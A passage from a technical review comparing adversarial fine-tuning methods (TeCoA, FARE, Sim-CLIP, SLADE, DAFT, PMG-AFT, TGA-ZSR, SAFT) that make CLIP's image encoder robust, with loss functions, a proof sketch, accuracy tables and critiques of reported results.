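| 13 zero-shot datasets, 1/255 | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| 13 zero-shot datasets, 4/255 | 9.8% | 9.6% |

The new recipe adds 17.4 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet and none on the other datasets. A model can evidently become much more robust on its training classes without becoming more robust on new ones, so robust accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to zero-shot robustness. Later papers often use the new recipe for their TeCoA baseline, as *Quality Text, Robust Vision* does, so their ImageNet figures are not comparable with the original ones.

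The robust accuracy of under 10% at 4/255 bears out an early objection. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) pointed out that Mao and colleagues had shown TeCoA to work only against extremely small perturbations. That was true of the original model, but the method also works with larger training budgets. Schlarmann and colleagues trained the larger ViT-L/14 at 2/255 and 4/255 and obtained these averages on the 13 zero-shot datasets:

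| Image encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA² | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |

Doubling the perturbation budget used in training raises accuracy against the stronger attack by 4.9 points, but it doesn't help against the weaker attack and lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.8 points. Anyone training such a model therefore has to decide in advance how large an attack to prepare for.

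Part of TeCoA⁴'s 31.9% robust average does not come from recognising images. The tumour dataset contributes 3.4 points of that average. It has two classes, and TeCoA⁴ scores 50.0% on its clean images and 44.0% at 4/255. A model that gave the same answer for every image would also score about 50%, and no attack could lower its score.

### Only ImageNet's class names

Schlarmann and colleagues make two criticisms of the TeCoA loss. One is that it uses only the text embeddings of ImageNet's classes. Training can therefore lower the loss by changing features that other descriptions depend on, and no term in the loss penalises this.

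The results for individual datasets fit that account. The table compares the original ViT-L/14 with TeCoA²:

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | TeCoA², clean | TeCoA², 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| STL-10 (everyday categories) | 99.3% | 96.1% | 88.7% |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 93.2% | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 51.8% | 27.6% |
| Cars (models) | 77.9% | 50.1% | 22.2% |
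| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 62.6% | 26.1% | 12.8% |

Clean accuracy rises by five points on ImageNet and falls by nearly 28 points on car models. Classifying pets and classifying cars both require fine distinctions, but ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds and only general types of car, such as "convertible" and "minivan". Under attack, TeCoA² keeps 87% of its clean accuracy on pets and 44% on cars.

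Two of the 13 zero-shot datasets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, show ImageNet classes in other styles, such as paintings and drawings, so they do not test new class names. Leaving them out lowers TeCoA²'s average robust accuracy at 2/255 only slightly, from 43.6% to 42.1%.

Training on class names can't explain every loss in accuracy, though. FARE, which uses no labels, keeps about 70% clean accuracy on both cars and flowers with the same training images and budget, but drops to 25.4% on satellite images, slightly below TeCoA. That loss probably comes from adversarial training on ImageNet images in general, whatever the targets.

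### The length of the embedding

The other criticism concerns the cosine. Multiplying an embedding by any positive number α leaves its direction unchanged:

cos(α φ(x), ψ(t)) = cos(φ(x), ψ(t))

TeCoA's loss does not depend on the length of an image's embedding, so fine-tuning may scale each embedding by a different, arbitrary factor as a side effect of changing its direction.

Schlarmann and colleagues measured the total change as the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original embeddings of 500 ImageNet images. On clean images, it averaged 236.9 for TeCoA² and 292.7 for TeCoA⁴. An attack at 4/255 moved the original encoder's embeddings by 903.8. Attacking TeCoA² in the same way raised its distance from the original clean embeddings only from 236.9 to 301.9. The fine-tuned encoder's embeddings are thus fairly stable under attack, but they differ from the ones CLIP originally produced.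 The squared distance combines changes in direction and length, so it does not show how much the length changed.

An embedding's length doesn't affect zero-shot classification, because the classifier uses the same cosine similarity as the loss. So of the two criticisms, only the one about ImageNet's class names applies here.

Both problems can affect a multimodal language model, because its connector was trained on the original encoder's vectors, which were not rescaled to a standard length. In the first version of LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix, so doubling the length of a patch vector doubles the length of the visual token that reaches the language model.

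In addition, TeCoA's loss applies to the final embedding of the whole image, while LLaVA uses patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Fine-tuning changes those vectors too, but nothing in the loss keeps their direction or length close to the original.

When Schlarmann and colleagues put TeCoA⁴ into LLaVA without retraining anything else, LLaVA's CIDEr score on clean COCO images fell from 115.5 to 88.3. This result does not show how much of the drop came from the change in embedding length and how much from the dependence on ImageNet's class names. The researchers suggest that retraining the connector could correct the length problem, but they see no easy solution for the dependence on class names. If fine-tuning has removed the visual details that distinguish one car model from another, a new connector cannot recover them.

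## How can CLIP be made robust without labels?

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) to make CLIP's image encoder robust while keeping its original embeddings. FARE trains the encoder to give an adversarial image the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image. This requires only images and a copy of CLIP's image encoder, with no labels, captions or text encoder. TeCoA, by contrast, trains the encoder to match an adversarial image with the right class description.

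### The loss

For an image x, the FARE loss is

L(φ, x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ is the encoder in training, φ₀ a frozen copy of the original, and ‖·‖² the squared straight-line distance between two embeddings.

The loss also covers clean images, although it has no separate term for them. The clean image x is within the perturbation budget, so the maximum is at least the squared distance for z = x. If the loss for an image is L, the new embeddings of the clean image and of all its permitted perturbations lie within √L of the original clean embedding.

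TeCoA's gradient is almost zero once the image matches the right description much better than the others. FARE's gradient with respect to the embedding is 2(φ(z) − φ₀(x)), which is zero only when the new encoder's embedding of the perturbed image, φ(z), equals the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, φ₀(x). Matching this target also fixes the embedding's length, which has no effect on the cosine similarity TeCoA uses. But because the target comes from the original encoder, if CLIP misclassifies a clean image, FARE trains the new encoder to repeat the error.

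### The training loop and its cost

The training loop has five steps:

1. Make two copies of CLIP's image encoder and freeze one of them.
2. Compute the frozen copy's embedding of each clean image in the batch.
3. Add a little random noise to each image, then run ten PGD steps of 1/255 to push the trainable copy's embedding as far from the target as the budget allows.
4. Update the trainable copy to reduce the squared distance.
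5. Continue with the next batch, passing over ImageNet twice and ignoring its labels.

The noise in the third step is essential at the start, when the two copies are identical. Their distance for the clean image is then zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero. Without the noise, PGD would have no direction to follow.

Schlarmann and colleagues tuned the settings on the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered average clean accuracy on the 13 zero-shot datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. They chose the lower rate. Replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences changed no result by more than half a percentage point.

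FARE reportedly takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP, which matches a count of forward and backward passes. Two epochs on 1.28 million images, with ten attack steps per image, take 25.6 million passes. OpenAI trained CLIP for 32 epochs on 400 million images, which took 12.8 billion passes, so the ratio is exactly 0.2%. Counting the weight update as an eleventh pass per image raises it to 0.22%. TeCoA takes about the same compute with these settings, so compute is not FARE's advantage over it.

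### Why FARE can be a plug-in replacement

If the new encoder produces nearly the same vectors as the original for ordinary images, a multimodal model's connector and language model can stay as they are.

On clean ImageNet images, Schlarmann and colleagues found that the average squared distance from the original embeddings was 32.7 for FARE², about a seventh of TeCoA²'s 236.9. An attack at 4/255 raised FARE²'s distance to 103.9. Training at the larger budget, as in FARE⁴, increased the distance on clean images to 47.6 but reduced it under attack to 81.9.

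The argument has a gap, because FARE's loss, like TeCoA's, covers only the whole-image vector and not the patch vectors that LLaVA uses. Early experiments by Schlarmann and colleagues suggested that the whole-image vector was enough, and that including the patch vectors in the loss took more memory without improving results. In practice the replacement works fairly well. LLaVA's CIDEr score on clean COCO images is 109.9 with FARE² and 115.5 with the original encoder.

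Some multimodal models fine-tune their image encoder along with the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after that training, so that it would preserve the fine-tuned encoder's behavior. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) introduces LEAF, which applies a similar loss to CLIP's text encoder.

### How much does the theorem guarantee?

Zero-shot classification depends on cosines between image and text embeddings, while FARE limits the distance between two image embeddings. Theorem 3.1 in *Robust CLIP* connects the two. For any image x and text t,

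|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min( 2/‖φ₀(x)‖, 2/‖φ(x)‖ ) · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖

where ψ is the text encoder. If fine-tuning moves an image's embedding only slightly, its similarity to every possible description changes only slightly, including descriptions that nobody considered during training.

In the proof, u is the original image embedding, v is the new one, and w is the text embedding scaled to length 1.

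1. A cosine is the dot product of w with the image embedding scaled to length 1. The change in cosine is therefore the dot product of w with u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖. Since w has length 1, the change can't exceed the length of that difference.
2. Subtracting and adding v/‖u‖ splits the difference into (u − v)/‖u‖ and v/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖.
3. The first part has length ‖u − v‖/‖u‖. The second has length |‖v‖ − ‖u‖|/‖u‖, which is no larger, because the lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between them.
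4. Together the two parts have length at most 2‖u − v‖/‖u‖. Exchanging u and v gives the same bound with ‖v‖ in the denominator, and the smaller of the two bounds holds.

These steps don't require both embeddings to come from the same image, so the bound also holds if v is the new encoder's embedding of an adversarial image.

If an embedding has length 20 and fine-tuning shifts it by 2, the theorem limits the change in any cosine to 2 × 2/20 = 0.2. The true limit is about half that, because a shift of 2 can turn a vector of length 20 by at most about six degrees, which changes a cosine by no more than about 0.1.

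Whether 0.2 is small depends on the gap between an image's similarity to the right class and its similarity to the wrong ones. *Robust CLIP* does not report typical gaps, but CLIP's temperature of about 0.01 suggests their size. At that temperature, a gap of 0.046 gives the right description a 99% probability against a single wrong one, so many correct predictions probably have gaps of only a few hundredths. The similarity to the right class could fall by 0.2 while the similarity to a wrong one rose by 0.2, closing a gap of 0.4. The theorem guarantees that a gap of 0.05 survives only if the shift stays below 0.25.

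The measured shifts are much larger. A mean squared distance of 32.7 corresponds to a typical distance of 5.7, and 81.9 to about 9. At an assumed length of 20, the theorem would allow cosines to change by 0.57 and 0.9, so it guarantees nothing about the predictions.

FARE still classifies well because the theorem assumes that the whole shift points in the most harmful direction. In ViT-L/14's 768-dimensional embedding space, a shift of 5.7 in a random direction would typically have a component of only about 0.2 along any given text embedding, changing the cosine by about 0.01. An attacker does not choose directions at random, so the evidence for robustness has to come from experiments. The theorem explains why a smaller distance should help with every description at once.

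### FARE and TeCoA on classification

Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 with both methods, using the same images and settings, then ran two 100-step APGD attacks on each model.

| Image encoder | 13 datasets, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA² | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% |
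| FARE² | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% |
| FARE⁴ | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% |

On clean images from the 13 zero-shot datasets, FARE is about seven points more accurate than TeCoA at either training budget. Under attack, FARE⁴ leads TeCoA⁴ by 3.6 points at 2/255, but the two are nearly level at 4/255. The half-point difference at 4/255 comes from the two-class tumour dataset, on which FARE⁴ does no better than guessing. Without that dataset, the averages are 31.0% and 30.9%.

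TeCoA does better than FARE when the attack exceeds the training budget. At 4/255, TeCoA² beats FARE² by 6.5 points. The same happened when Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 at 1/255. The two methods were level against attacks of 1/255, but at 2/255 TeCoA scored 26.6% and FARE 20.1%. This may be because FARE returns each embedding to its original CLIP position, even if that was close to a wrong class, while TeCoA can move embeddings further from the boundary between classes. FARE is therefore best trained at the largest attack budget it is expected to face.

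On ImageNet itself, TeCoA scores higher than FARE in every comparison, by as much as 20.7 points, as expected given that it trained on the class names used in the test. On ImageNet-Sketch, which uses the same classes, TeCoA also does better under attack, but FARE does slightly better on clean images.

Comparing models trained with the same perturbation budget understates FARE's usefulness. FARE⁴ and TeCoA² have similar clean accuracy on the 13 datasets (61.1% and 60.0%), but FARE⁴ is more robust at both test budgets, by 2.3 and 5.4 points. If losing about 12 points of clean accuracy is acceptable, FARE is the better choice unless the classes are ImageNet's.

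### Sim-CLIP: a cosine loss and a moving target

Hossain and Imteaj (2024) argue in *Sim-CLIP* that squared distance works poorly for high-dimensional embeddings and favours low-level features over meaning, because it "operates at the pixel level". The second objection is mistaken, since FARE compares embeddings, not pixels. Also, the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so switching to cosine similarity changes only how the loss treats length.

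Sim-CLIP also changes the target. It uses a Siamese design, in which two copies of the encoder share the same weights. One copy processes the clean image, giving the embedding c, and the other processes the adversarial image, giving a. The loss is

L = −½ [ cos(a, sg(c)) + cos(c, sg(a)) ]

where sg, the stop-gradient, means that training treats the embedding in brackets as a constant. The first term moves the adversarial embedding towards the clean one, and the second does the reverse.

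This loss does not include the original CLIP, so an encoder could minimize it, reaching −1, by giving every image the same embedding. Such an encoder would be useless, a failure researchers call collapse. Sim-CLIP starts from CLIP's weights and trains for only two passes over ImageNet at a low learning rate, which probably keeps it close to the original. But the loss does not require it to stay close and, like TeCoA's, does not constrain the embedding's length.

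Hossain and Imteaj rely on the stop-gradient to prevent collapse, but it can't do so in the formula as printed. One term's gradient flows through the adversarial copy and the other's through the clean copy. Because the copies share their weights, the two gradients add up to half the gradient of −cos(a, c) without the stop-gradient. Halving a gradient does not change its direction, and AdamW, the optimiser they use, largely cancels constant factors. SimSiam, the earlier method they take the idea from, adds a small prediction network to one side so that the two sides differ. The paper mentions that one output "is projected" to match the other, so Sim-CLIP's code may do something similar.

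The description of the attack is also inconsistent. Hossain and Imteaj say that they discard ImageNet's labels, but their attack formula raises a cross-entropy loss on the true label. Anyone reproducing the method would have to check whether the code uses the labels.

The reported gains in classification are small. On six zero-shot datasets, Sim-CLIP⁴ averages 38.3% at 2/255 and 24.4% at 4/255, compared with 36.4% and 24.0% for FARE⁴. With 500 images per dataset, chance can move such an average by about 1.7 points. Most of the lead at 2/255 comes from the satellite images (18.6% for Sim-CLIP⁴) and the two-class tumour dataset (53.0%), and neither score is far above guessing. Hossain and Imteaj report larger gains when the encoders are used in language models, measured with the older single-precision attack.

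### SLADE: matching patches as well as whole images

Hossain and Imteaj, in *SLADE*, published at the CVPR conference in 2025, add a second comparison to this approach. The global loss compares the clean and adversarial images as wholes, and the patch loss compares them region by region. A weight λ sets the balance:

L = λ · L(patch) + (1 − λ) · L(global)

SLADE's patch loss is meant to preserve fine detail that a single vector for the whole image may miss. This seems sensible for a language model that receives patch vectors. But SLADE's patches are 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 pixels, while ViT-L/14 divides images into patches of 14 by 14, so the loss may not act directly on the vectors that LLaVA uses.

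Hossain and Imteaj chose λ by training for one pass at 4/255 and scoring the captions of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo on 500 COCO images. Both models did best at λ = 0.6 and worse with either loss alone. Patch size made little difference. Under attack, LLaVA scored 98.2 CIDEr with the smaller patches and 97.6 with the larger ones. Hossain and Imteaj adopted the larger patches because they need less memory. Training without the stop-gradient quickly drove the loss to −1, so the stop-gradient does have an effect in their code. This suggests that the code contains some asymmetry missing from Sim-CLIP's printed formula.

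On the same six datasets as Sim-CLIP, SLADE⁴ averages 37.4% at 2/255, two points more than FARE⁴ in the same test. Its clean average is 56.4%, about one point above FARE⁴'s.

The results for larger perturbations are hard to interpret. Hossain and Imteaj report an average accuracy of 23.2% for FARE⁴ at 8/255, but Schlarmann and colleagues measured 23.6% on these datasets at 4/255. Doubling the perturbation limit should have lowered accuracy considerably, so either the attack was much weaker or the stated limit is wrong. SLADE⁴'s one-point lead in Hossain and Imteaj's test is therefore poor evidence of robustness at 8/255.

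### Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning: adding captions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, keep FARE's loss and bring text back in the form of captions. Their method, DAFT, needs no class labels, but it does need a written description of every training image. The loss is

L = L(caption) + 0.5 · ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

L(caption) = max( cos(φ(z), ψ(wrong)) − cos(φ(z), ψ(own)) + 0.2, 0 )

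Here "own" is the image's caption, and "wrong" is the caption most similar to the adversarial image among the other 63 in the batch. The caption loss is zero only when the right caption leads by at least 0.2. If an image's similarity is 0.25 to its own caption and 0.20 to the closest wrong one, the loss is 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.15, so training continues to widen the gap even though the right caption already ranks first. The attack is designed to raise all of L, both by moving the embedding and by matching it with the wrong caption.

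Wang and colleagues trained on COCO, whose images come with human captions, and retrained FARE and TeCoA on the same images. They then tested different versions of the loss on 11 zero-shot datasets at 2/255:

| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class names and FARE's distance | 26.5% |
| Captions only | 33.7% |
| FARE's distance only | 37.7% |
| Captions and FARE's distance (DAFT) | 38.9% |

Adding class names to FARE's loss lowers performance by 11.2 points, while adding captions raises it by 1.2. COCO's labels cover only 80 kinds of object, so they give much less information about an image than a full sentence does. Most of DAFT's gain comes from its distance term, which needs no text.

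Robust accuracy fell to 0.2% when Wang and colleagues used the least similar wrong caption in the batch instead of the most similar. They explain that this comparison is too easy, so the encoder stops learning from the loss. That can't be the full explanation if the distance term was still in place, because training with that term alone gave 37.7%.

DAFT scores 1.2 points higher than FARE at 2/255 and 1.4 points higher at 4/255, but 0.9 points lower on clean images, and each training step takes about 2% longer. Inside LLaVA, it scores about two CIDEr points higher under attack. With 1,000 images per dataset, the sampling error of each average is a little under one point, so the improvement is probably real but small.

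The choice of training images has a much larger effect. Schlarmann and colleagues used the same pair of APGD attacks on 13 datasets, including all 11 used here, so their results for models trained on ImageNet can be averaged over the same 11. All the models below were trained at 4/255.

| Method | Training images | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | COCO | 40.4% | 26.9% | 16.5% |
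| TeCoA | ImageNet | 54.6% | 41.7% | 30.6% |
| FARE | COCO | 58.3% | 37.7% | 21.6% |
| FARE | ImageNet | 62.6% | 45.9% | 31.0% |
| DAFT | COCO | 57.4% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

FARE trained on ImageNet beats DAFT trained on COCO by 7.0 points at 2/255 and 8.0 points at 4/255. These results come from two laboratories, and the models may differ in the amount of training as well as the images. Still, the gap is several times larger than the gain from captions. FARE can in principle use any images, but these results suggest that it benefits from a large and varied set. Wang and colleagues chose COCO because they had limited computing resources and because ImageNet lacks good captions, so it is unknown whether captions would still help on a dataset of ImageNet's size.

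Another way to combine text with FARE's approach is to train separate encoders and merge them. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one copy of CLIP's image encoder to keep adversarial images aligned with text, as in TeCoA, and another to keep their embeddings unchanged, as in FARE. Each copy makes its own adversarial images, and an extra loss term lets the two learn from each other. The encoder meant for use is a third one, produced by a moving average of their weights.

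## Can fine-tuning keep more of CLIP's accuracy?

TeCoA makes CLIP more robust but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, and later fine-tuning methods try to reduce that loss. Some keep the encoder close to the original CLIP. Others replace the one-line class descriptions with richer text, or train on different images. The improvements are smaller than in many headline figures, because some disappear when the test uses AutoAttack instead of plain PGD. Still, some of the loss is avoidable. In one comparison on 14 datasets, TeCoA lost 10.7 points of clean accuracy, while a method that trains on captioned web images lost 6.2 points and was also more robust.

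### What the encoder overfits to

Even when fine-tuned on unaltered images, CLIP can overfit, meaning that it improves on its training dataset and gets worse on others. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the ViT-B/32 encoder on 100,000 unaltered ImageNet images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, but the average on 14 other datasets fell from 62.0% to 60.5%. Fine-tuning on 100,000 captioned images from the web left both figures almost unchanged, at 59.7% and 62.1%.

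Adversarial fine-tuning lowers CLIP's clean accuracy more than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked how far the encoder's weights moved from their starting values during training on Tiny-ImageNet, and found that they moved further with adversarial images than with ordinary ones. The paper suggests this is because adversarial images lie far from ordinary ones, so the weights have to change more before the encoder can classify them. Average clean accuracy on 16 datasets fell from 60.0% to 54.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 47.0% after adversarial fine-tuning with TeCoA.

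The encoder overfits partly to the class names. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* measured how different training attacks affect the similarity between 10,000 ImageNet images and text describing them. Clean images had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 to their class descriptions and 0.313 to detailed captions. TeCoA's attack cut the similarity to the class descriptions by more than half, to 0.120, but reduced the similarity to the captions only to 0.203. Training on such images teaches the encoder to preserve information about the class much more than the rest of the image's content.

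It also overfits to the images themselves. Xing and colleagues tested PMG-AFT, a refinement of TeCoA, on clean images after training it on adversarial ImageNet images:

| Test set | Original CLIP | PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.8% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 65.1% | 59.9% |
| ObjectNet (objects at odd angles and in odd places) | 33.3% | 21.5% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that standard models misclassify) | 29.7% | 12.3% |

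ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A use only ImageNet classes, so unfamiliar class names cannot explain those losses. Fine-tuning made the encoder more accurate on ImageNet's own photographs, even though it trained only on attacked versions of them, but less accurate on the same kinds of objects in other settings.

### Guidance from the original CLIP

PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning), the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss:

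L = CE(P_adv, y) + α · KL(P_adv ‖ P_orig) + β · KL(P_adv ‖ P_clean)

Here CE is TeCoA's cross-entropy loss for the correct class y, and the three P terms are class probabilities. P_adv is what the encoder in training gives for the adversarial image, P_orig is what a frozen copy of the original CLIP gives for the same adversarial image, and P_clean is what the encoder in training gives for the clean image. KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) log(P(k)/Q(k)) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are equal. The weights α and β are both 1.

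If the original CLIP gives a picture 70% for "tabby cat" and 25% for "tiger cat", training the fine-tuned model to match those probabilities preserves the resemblance between the two classes, which a one-hot label leaves out. AGFT, published in March 2026, also relies on this by training on soft predictions instead of hard labels.

Wang and colleagues added the terms one at a time. They trained ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255 and averaged over 16 datasets, with PGD at the same budget as the test attack:

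| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 47.0% | 27.0% |
| TeCoA and the original model's predictions | 58.3% | 28.4% |
| Both added terms (PMG-AFT) | 55.7% | 32.0% |

Guidance from the original model recovers almost all the lost clean accuracy but adds little robustness, because the frozen CLIP is itself easy to fool. The two encoders are identical at the start of training, so an image that misleads one misleads the other, and the guidance then contains the same mistake. The guidance mainly keeps the fine-tuned encoder close to the original. The term that compares adversarial and clean predictions adds 3.6 points of robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

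The attack in this test was weak, since it left undefended CLIP with 17.4% accuracy and as much as 42.2% on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, undefended CLIP scored 1.7%, TeCoA 10.3% and PMG-AFT 17.9%, so PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA does not depend on the weak attack. PMG-AFT takes longer to train, with each pass over the training images taking 849 seconds instead of 551.

When Wang and colleagues replaced PMG-AFT's comparison of probabilities with a straight-line distance between embeddings, clean accuracy dropped to 38.3% and robust accuracy to 22.9%, both below TeCoA. FARE also uses a straight-line distance but preserves clean accuracy well, probably because it pulls the adversarial image's embedding towards the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. This version of PMG-AFT instead pulled it towards the original CLIP's embedding of the adversarial image, which an attack may already have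 moved to the wrong place.

### Guidance from attention maps

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, looked at which parts of an image match its class description. They took the dot product of each patch vector with the text embedding of the correct class:

A(j) = v(j) · ψ(t_y)

where v(j) is the vector for patch j. ViT-B/32 has 49 patches, so the values form a 7 by 7 map, which they enlarged and normalised. Attacks shift this map. In the case of a German shepherd that CLIP took for a rickshaw after an attack, the map at first centred on the dog's head and then moved elsewhere.

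Their method, TGA-ZSR (text-guided attention for zero-shot robustness), penalises such shifts:

L = CE + α · ‖A(z) − A₀(x)‖ + β · ‖A(x) − A₀(x)‖

A₀ is the original CLIP's map, A is the map of the encoder being trained, x is the clean image and z is the adversarial one. The α term restores the map under attack, and the β term keeps it unchanged on clean images. Unlike PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR always uses the original model's map of the clean image as its target. With the cross-entropy loss alone, the encoder's accuracy was 45.0% on clean images and 29.5% under PGD. Adding the α term raised these figures to 50.0% and 31.7%, and adding the β term as well raised them to 56.5% and 42.0%.

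The maps sometimes highlight irrelevant parts of a picture. For their extension Comp-TGA, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, compute a further map from the sentence "This is not a photo of a [class]", which is meant to pick out the background. They then multiply the maps patch by patch:

A_comp = A · (1 − A_non)

Suppose a patch on the object has the value 0.9 in the class map and 0.2 in the background map, while a patch of grass has 0.6 and 0.8. The combined values are 0.72 for the object and 0.12 for the grass, so the ratio of object to grass rises from 1.5 to 6.

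Yu and colleagues trained every method on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32 and a budget of 1/255. These are their averages over 16 datasets, at the same test budget:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 45.8% | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| PMG-AFT | 46.6% | 32.5% | 30.8% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.4% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Comp-TGA | 55.4% | 44.5% | 31.4% |

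Comp-TGA leads PMG-AFT by 12.0 points under PGD but by only 0.6 points under AutoAttack, where TGA-ZSR has no lead over PMG-AFT. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the improvement against AutoAttack is limited.

Even the last column overstates how well the attention methods perform. Yu and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR with β set to 0.05 for the PGD test and 0.009 for the AutoAttack test, so the two columns describe different encoders. The clean average of 56.4% is for the encoder tested with PGD. Someone deploying the model would have to choose one encoder without knowing which attack to expect.

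Other laboratories have obtained very different results with TGA-ZSR. When Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, it scored 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, about the same as undefended CLIP's 0.05%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports 10.3% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, less than half of TeCoA's 21.8%. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained it on Tiny-ImageNet and saw only a modest drop, from 31.5% under PGD to 28.9% under AutoAttack. TGA-ZSR's robustness evidently depends on training details.

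### Better descriptions of each class

The descriptions of different classes often have similar embeddings, so an attack only has to move an image's embedding slightly to bring it closer to a wrong class. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* introduced LAAT in 2023, which spreads the text embeddings apart with an expansion algorithm and uses them as training targets. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, LAAT was about as robust as TeCoA, scoring within a point of it under both PGD (28.0%) and AutoAttack (27.5%), but its clean accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

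Zhang and colleagues computed adversarial images for six ImageNet animal classes by lowering each image's similarity to "A photo of a {label}", the single template that most training attacks use. They then measured the images' similarity to richer descriptions of the same class. One set of descriptions, CuPL, was generated by a language model and included sentences such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". Every attack lowered the similarity to the template, but only 64.8% lowered the similarity to the CuPL descriptions, and only 28.6% lowered a score called WCA, which compares such descriptions with crops of the image. Some attacked images matched the richer descriptions better than the clean images had.

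This result does not show that longer descriptions protect CLIP, because the attacks targeted a single template. An attacker who knew that the classifier used CuPL could target its descriptions instead. Random crops also disrupt perturbations that weren't designed to withstand them. The result matters for training because an encoder trained on template attacks may learn to resist perturbations that work against only one way of naming the class.

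Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SAFT (semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning), has four steps:

1. Ask a language model to describe each class, for instance with the question "What does a {label} look like?"
2. Rank the descriptions by the cosine similarity of their text embeddings to that of the class name, to remove hallucinations, and keep the best five.
3. Compute adversarial images that lower the average similarity to all five.
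4. Update the image encoder to raise that average again.

The average in the third step is simpler than it sounds. If u is the image embedding scaled to length 1, and w(1) to w(5) are the text embeddings scaled in the same way, then

(1/5) Σ u · w(k) = u · w̄

where w̄ is the mean of the five text embeddings. Attacking five descriptions is the same as attacking one averaged description. SAFT therefore gives each class a better target, in much the same way as CLIP's 80 averaged templates do for classification, and does not require the image to match every description separately.

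In the experiments, SAFT uses these targets within TGA-ZSR's loss. After training ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, SAFT averaged 35.4% accuracy under PGD over 15 zero-shot datasets, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Under AutoAttack, SAFT averaged 30.1% and TGA-ZSR 28.9%. SAFT's clean accuracy was 0.7 points higher.

Robust accuracy varies erratically with the number of descriptions. Zhang and colleagues tried every number from one to ten on four datasets. Average robust accuracy was 50.3% with one description, 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. TGA-ZSR, the method SAFT builds on, averaged 47.1% on the same datasets, better than half of the ten settings. These swings suggest that richer descriptions don't reliably help. The choice of five was based on three of the zero-shot test sets, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is.

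The results were different when the models were trained on ImageNet. A version of SAFT that used descriptions from GPT-4o-mini, which was also given five example images per class, averaged 63.7% on clean images and 31.7% under PGD. PMG-AFT averaged 55.0% and 32.8%. SAFT's 8.7-point gain in clean accuracy would be well worth the 1.1-point drop in robustness if it held up under stronger attacks, but this comparison used only PGD. SAFT also uses the same loss function as TGA-ZSR, whose robustness collapsed under AutoAttack when Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet.

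### A caption for every image

Even a detailed class description is the same for every image in the class, whereas a caption can mention details of a single image, such as a dog's colour and the sofa it lies on. DAFT combined captions with FARE's distance, but only on COCO. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* tests a similar combination on ImageNet. It uses InternVL-2.5-8B, a multimodal language model, to describe each image in about 50 words, which is roughly the most that CLIP's text encoder accepts.

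The method, QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), has the loss

L = ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² + λ · ℓ(z, caption)

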